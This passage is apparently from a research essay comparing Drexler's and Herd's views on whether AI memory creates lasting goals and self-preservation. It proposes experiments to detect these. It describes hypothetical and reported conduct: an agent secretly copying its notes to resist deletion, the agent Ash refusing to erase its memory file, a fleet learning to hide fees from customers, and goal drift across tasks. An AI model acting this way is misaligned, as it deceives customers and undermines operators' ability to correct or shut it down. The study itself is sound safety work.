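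Drexler replies that the usual argument for expecting AI systems to preserve themselves and acquire resources applies only to systems that pursue final goals. He writes that people often forget this condition and apply the argument to every intelligent system.

His argument would not cover AI systems that copied themselves and competed for computing power, because selection would then favour the ones that lasted. In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much" and describes a similar dispute among academics. Three biologists and AI scholars warned of "Evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*, partly in reply to more optimistic arguments by Boudry and Simon Friederich.

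### Knowledge shared among many copies

Drexler agrees with Herd that lasting knowledge is valuable. He expects that as people give AI systems more complex work, they will want the systems to have "persistent world models, cumulative skills" and an understanding that carries over between contexts. But he denies that lasting knowledge requires a continuing self. He writes that a self with a drive to preserve itself "isn't even useful for performing tasks".

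Drexler's example is fleet learning, which he had illustrated with Tesla's cars in 2019. If the operators scrap one copy after an update, the others still have what it learned, so the knowledge outlasts any particular copy.

The example shows that knowledge can outlive any individual system, but an aim could be passed on in the same way. Suppose a fleet of travel assistants learned from its combined experience that customers complain less when small fees appear late in the booking. After the next update, every copy might hide the fees. Herd's mechanism would then have changed the whole fleet at once, with no self involved. Developers might still catch the change in testing before release.

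Drexler is also a little too quick to call self-preservation useless. An agent that does a six-month job well will back up its notes, because it needs them until the job is done. He could fairly answer that the backups protect the job and not the agent, since another copy of the agent could use the notes to finish the work.

Drexler's argument is strongest against the idea that intelligence naturally brings a will to live. It is weaker against Herd, who describes an assistant that refuses to erase an old agent even though the assistant itself has no wish to survive.

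### Lasting goals by design

In a footnote, Drexler concedes that AI systems can acquire goals or preserve themselves through reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of people, designs that maintain a goal over time, or economic pressure on AI systems and companies, to which he adds "beware!". He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular conditions and design choices. People can therefore deal with it through training, system design and regulation, which would be harder if the drives were inherent in intelligence.

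He doesn't think reinforcement learning automatically makes a system want reward, because rewards adjust the system's parameters and aren't something it collects. Learning to win a game doesn't by itself make a program want to play often, or at all. This is a good point about training that scores each game separately, but it is less reassuring when the reward spans many sessions, as in some of the methods for training memory.

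Drexler thinks chatbots say they want to survive because they imitate their training text, which was written by people who value their lives. He considers such patterns easier to change than an animal's drives because they depend on context. But a memory store can supply the same context in every session, so these patterns may last as long as the stored notes do.

Designs that maintain a goal are already common. *From Storage to Experience*, a 2026 survey of agent memory, describes storing high-level goals as a remedy for agents that drift away from their objectives, and adds that a shared memory of goals can coordinate the work of several agents. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists when people would want agents among the topics Drexler says little about. The sale of Dots and Muse suggests that people often want them. Drexler may be right that lasting agency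 is optional, but many developers are choosing it.

### Dividing an agent into parts

Drexler's position fits a wider idea that agency has separable parts. *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) lists these as goals, the ability to act, awareness of the situation, and the ability to plan. A person making tea supplies all four. A company has a goal and the legal power to act, but its board of directors supplies the awareness and planning. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes.

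On this account, lasting knowledge mainly adds to awareness. In the travel service, a store can hold ten years of preferences and could keep growing without ever containing a goal. The customer can set the goal, a stateless model can plan the trip, and the airline's website can issue the ticket.

Herd's argument raises a problem for this division. People write goals in words, and what the words cover depends on beliefs. If the awareness part's beliefs about who counts as a person change, the goal "Treat people honestly" requires different behavior. Such learning is usually welcome. An assistant that learns that a customer means "quiet" when she says "comfortable" can pursue her goal better. Herd thinks developers will find it hard to block the harmful beliefs while keeping the useful ones, because both come from the same kind of learning.

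*Decomposing Agency* suggests that a written goal could specify when the system should consult a person. For example, the assistant might have to ask whenever something it has learned would reverse an earlier decision. In the example of the old agent, it would have to ask as soon as b passed 0.625. The rule would work only if the assistant noticed the reversal, which requires a record of how it used to decide.

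The post also acknowledges that a strong planner might be hard to build without accidentally giving it a goal. About a year later, one of its writers said the post raised many more questions than it answered.

### Is memory necessary for general intelligence?

If general intelligence required memory, developers who wanted it would have to accept the risks that Herd describes. Two LessWrong users discussed this in early 2023, in the comments under a Bankless podcast interview with Yudkowsky. One of them, who is anonymous, imagined an AGI that takes a description of a job, does the job, and keeps nothing afterwards. The commenter expected engineers to build it this way because accumulated state makes software unreliable, which is why large internet companies build many of their services from stateless pieces. Any record that had to be kept would be readable text that a different model could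 take over.

The other, a computer scientist who posts as abramdemski, hesitated to call such a system AGI, because it would lack memory and the human abilities that build on memory. This was partly a disagreement about words, since the anonymous commenter could say that engineers would not build AGI in that sense. abramdemski mostly accepted the forecast that commercial systems would avoid accumulating state ("like 75% buy, not like 95%"), but still expected personal assistants that remember earlier conversations to be tempting. Such assistants are now on sale, though many of them keep their memories as text, as the anonymous commenter expected.

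abramdemski also described how a stateless system could have a lasting influence. Imagine a version of ChatGPT with human-level abilities that only tries to be helpful in each conversation. When managers at OpenAI ask it for advice, it reasons that ChatGPT helps people and recommends giving ChatGPT more computing power and more users. After ten years of such advice it might have enormous influence, although no conversation had any memory of the others. The anonymous commenter objected that "it" doesn't exist and that the agency belongs to the companies and governments using the system. abramdemski answered that this way of describing things would not change what happened.

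For safety purposes, abramdemski is right. A stateless system can also push steadily in one direction, so finding out what memory adds requires comparing a system that has memory with one that has the same weights but no memory.

### Aims that nobody requested

Experiments could help settle the dispute between Herd and Drexler. It would be useful to test whether a system carries over aims that nobody requested when it starts new tasks.

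Researchers could let a travel assistant handle 200 ordinary bookings and write its own notes. They would then give it an unrelated job, such as choosing a supplier of office chairs, in which one option would serve an aim the assistant might have picked up but would be worse for the new user. For comparison, they would give the same job to a copy with no notes and to a copy with equally long notes from another assistant.

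Suppose the assistant chose the worse option in 40 runs out of 100, and each of the others did so in five. Its notes would then be the likely cause, but they might contain an instruction, so the researchers would have to remove every sentence that stated a preference or told the assistant what to do, leaving only beliefs about the world. If the figure stayed near 40, that would be strong evidence for Herd's view. If it fell to five, the assistant would have been following written instructions, as Drexler would expect. The researchers would also have to rule out aims that users had asked for, which Tallam's ratchet experiment did not do.

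*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) gives a reason to expect Drexler's result. It describes current language models as rebuilding their objectives from the latest prompt at each turn, so that earlier commitments easily lose priority.

There is also some evidence for Herd. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents in a stock-trading simulation the goal of maximizing a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models largely kept to this goal under pressure. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from it, they often drifted too and failed to correct themselves. A record can thus change what a capable agent pursues while its instructions stay the same. However, the record came from another agent, and the task did not change.

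An agent can also drift away from its goal without acquiring a new one. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines goal drift as a gradual departure from the original instructions caused by biases that build up in memory. An agent could depart in a different direction each week and have no lasting aim. Drift would support Herd's view only if it kept going in the same direction across unrelated jobs. Even then the aim might be harmless, but *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that agents that hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct.

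### Notes that an agent protects

Another test is whether an agent protects its stored notes when no task needs them. Suppose an operator announces a plan to delete the notes folder at midnight, and the agent can copy files elsewhere. If the agent is halfway through a tax return, making a copy is ordinary good work and gives little evidence for either side. If every job is finished, a copy serves no task, so copying the folder secretly or arguing repeatedly against the deletion would count against Drexler.

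Herd's argument implies that an agent with memory is more likely to do this if it learns to think of itself as a person, not that every such agent will. His case would be stronger if agents with longer histories protected their notes more often than new agents with equally long files of unrelated facts. If agents with years of experience let their operators delete everything as readily as new ones did, that would support Drexler.

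The researchers should repeat the test with different instructions. OpenClaw's default file describes the agent's notes as its "continuity", which might encourage a model to play a character that fears losing them. If removing that sentence ended the protective behaviour, Drexler could attribute the behaviour to a design choice that people can reverse.

The OpenClaw agent Ash refused one person's demand to delete its memory file but later deleted it for somebody it took to be its owner. This does not show whether lasting knowledge makes a lasting agent, because nobody varied Ash's instructions or compared it with an agent that had a shorter history.

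### Parts that work together after the task ends

It would also be revealing if the parts of a system coordinated for a purpose beyond their task. Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) developed a way to measure coordination. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes his experiment, in which ten agents each proposed a whole number and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or the others' guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

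The game is harder than it sounds. Suppose the target is 57 and all ten agents guess 5. The total is 50, which is too low, so they all guess 6 and the total becomes 60. If they keep reacting in the same way, the total will alternate between 50 and 60. They need to work towards the same total while behaving differently from one another.

Riedl tested whether the agents' behaviour jointly contained information that no agent's behaviour contained alone. For example, suppose two agents each pick an odd or an even number at random. Knowing one choice doesn't help predict whether the sum is odd, but knowing both determines it. In the experiments, asking the agents to think about one another made the group's behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when the agents were both aligned with each other and different enough to be complementary.

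Herd and Drexler can both accept this result, because the coordination was on a task the researchers had set. To test between their positions, researchers would have to make similar measurements after a task had ended. They could give the parts of the travel service unrelated jobs and check whether the parts' choices still combined to keep the customer dependent on the service. The shared store would have to be free of written goals, since developers use those to coordinate agents deliberately.

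Coordination that continued under these conditions would be the best evidence that lasting knowledge had produced a lasting agent. It would go further than Herd's argument, which is about a single agent's beliefs. If the coordination stopped when the task ended, or appeared only when the store contained a written goal, Drexler's account would explain it better. The researchers would also need to run the same parts with empty stores, because copies of one model may favour the same outcome without sharing any notes, as in abramdemski's story about ChatGPT.
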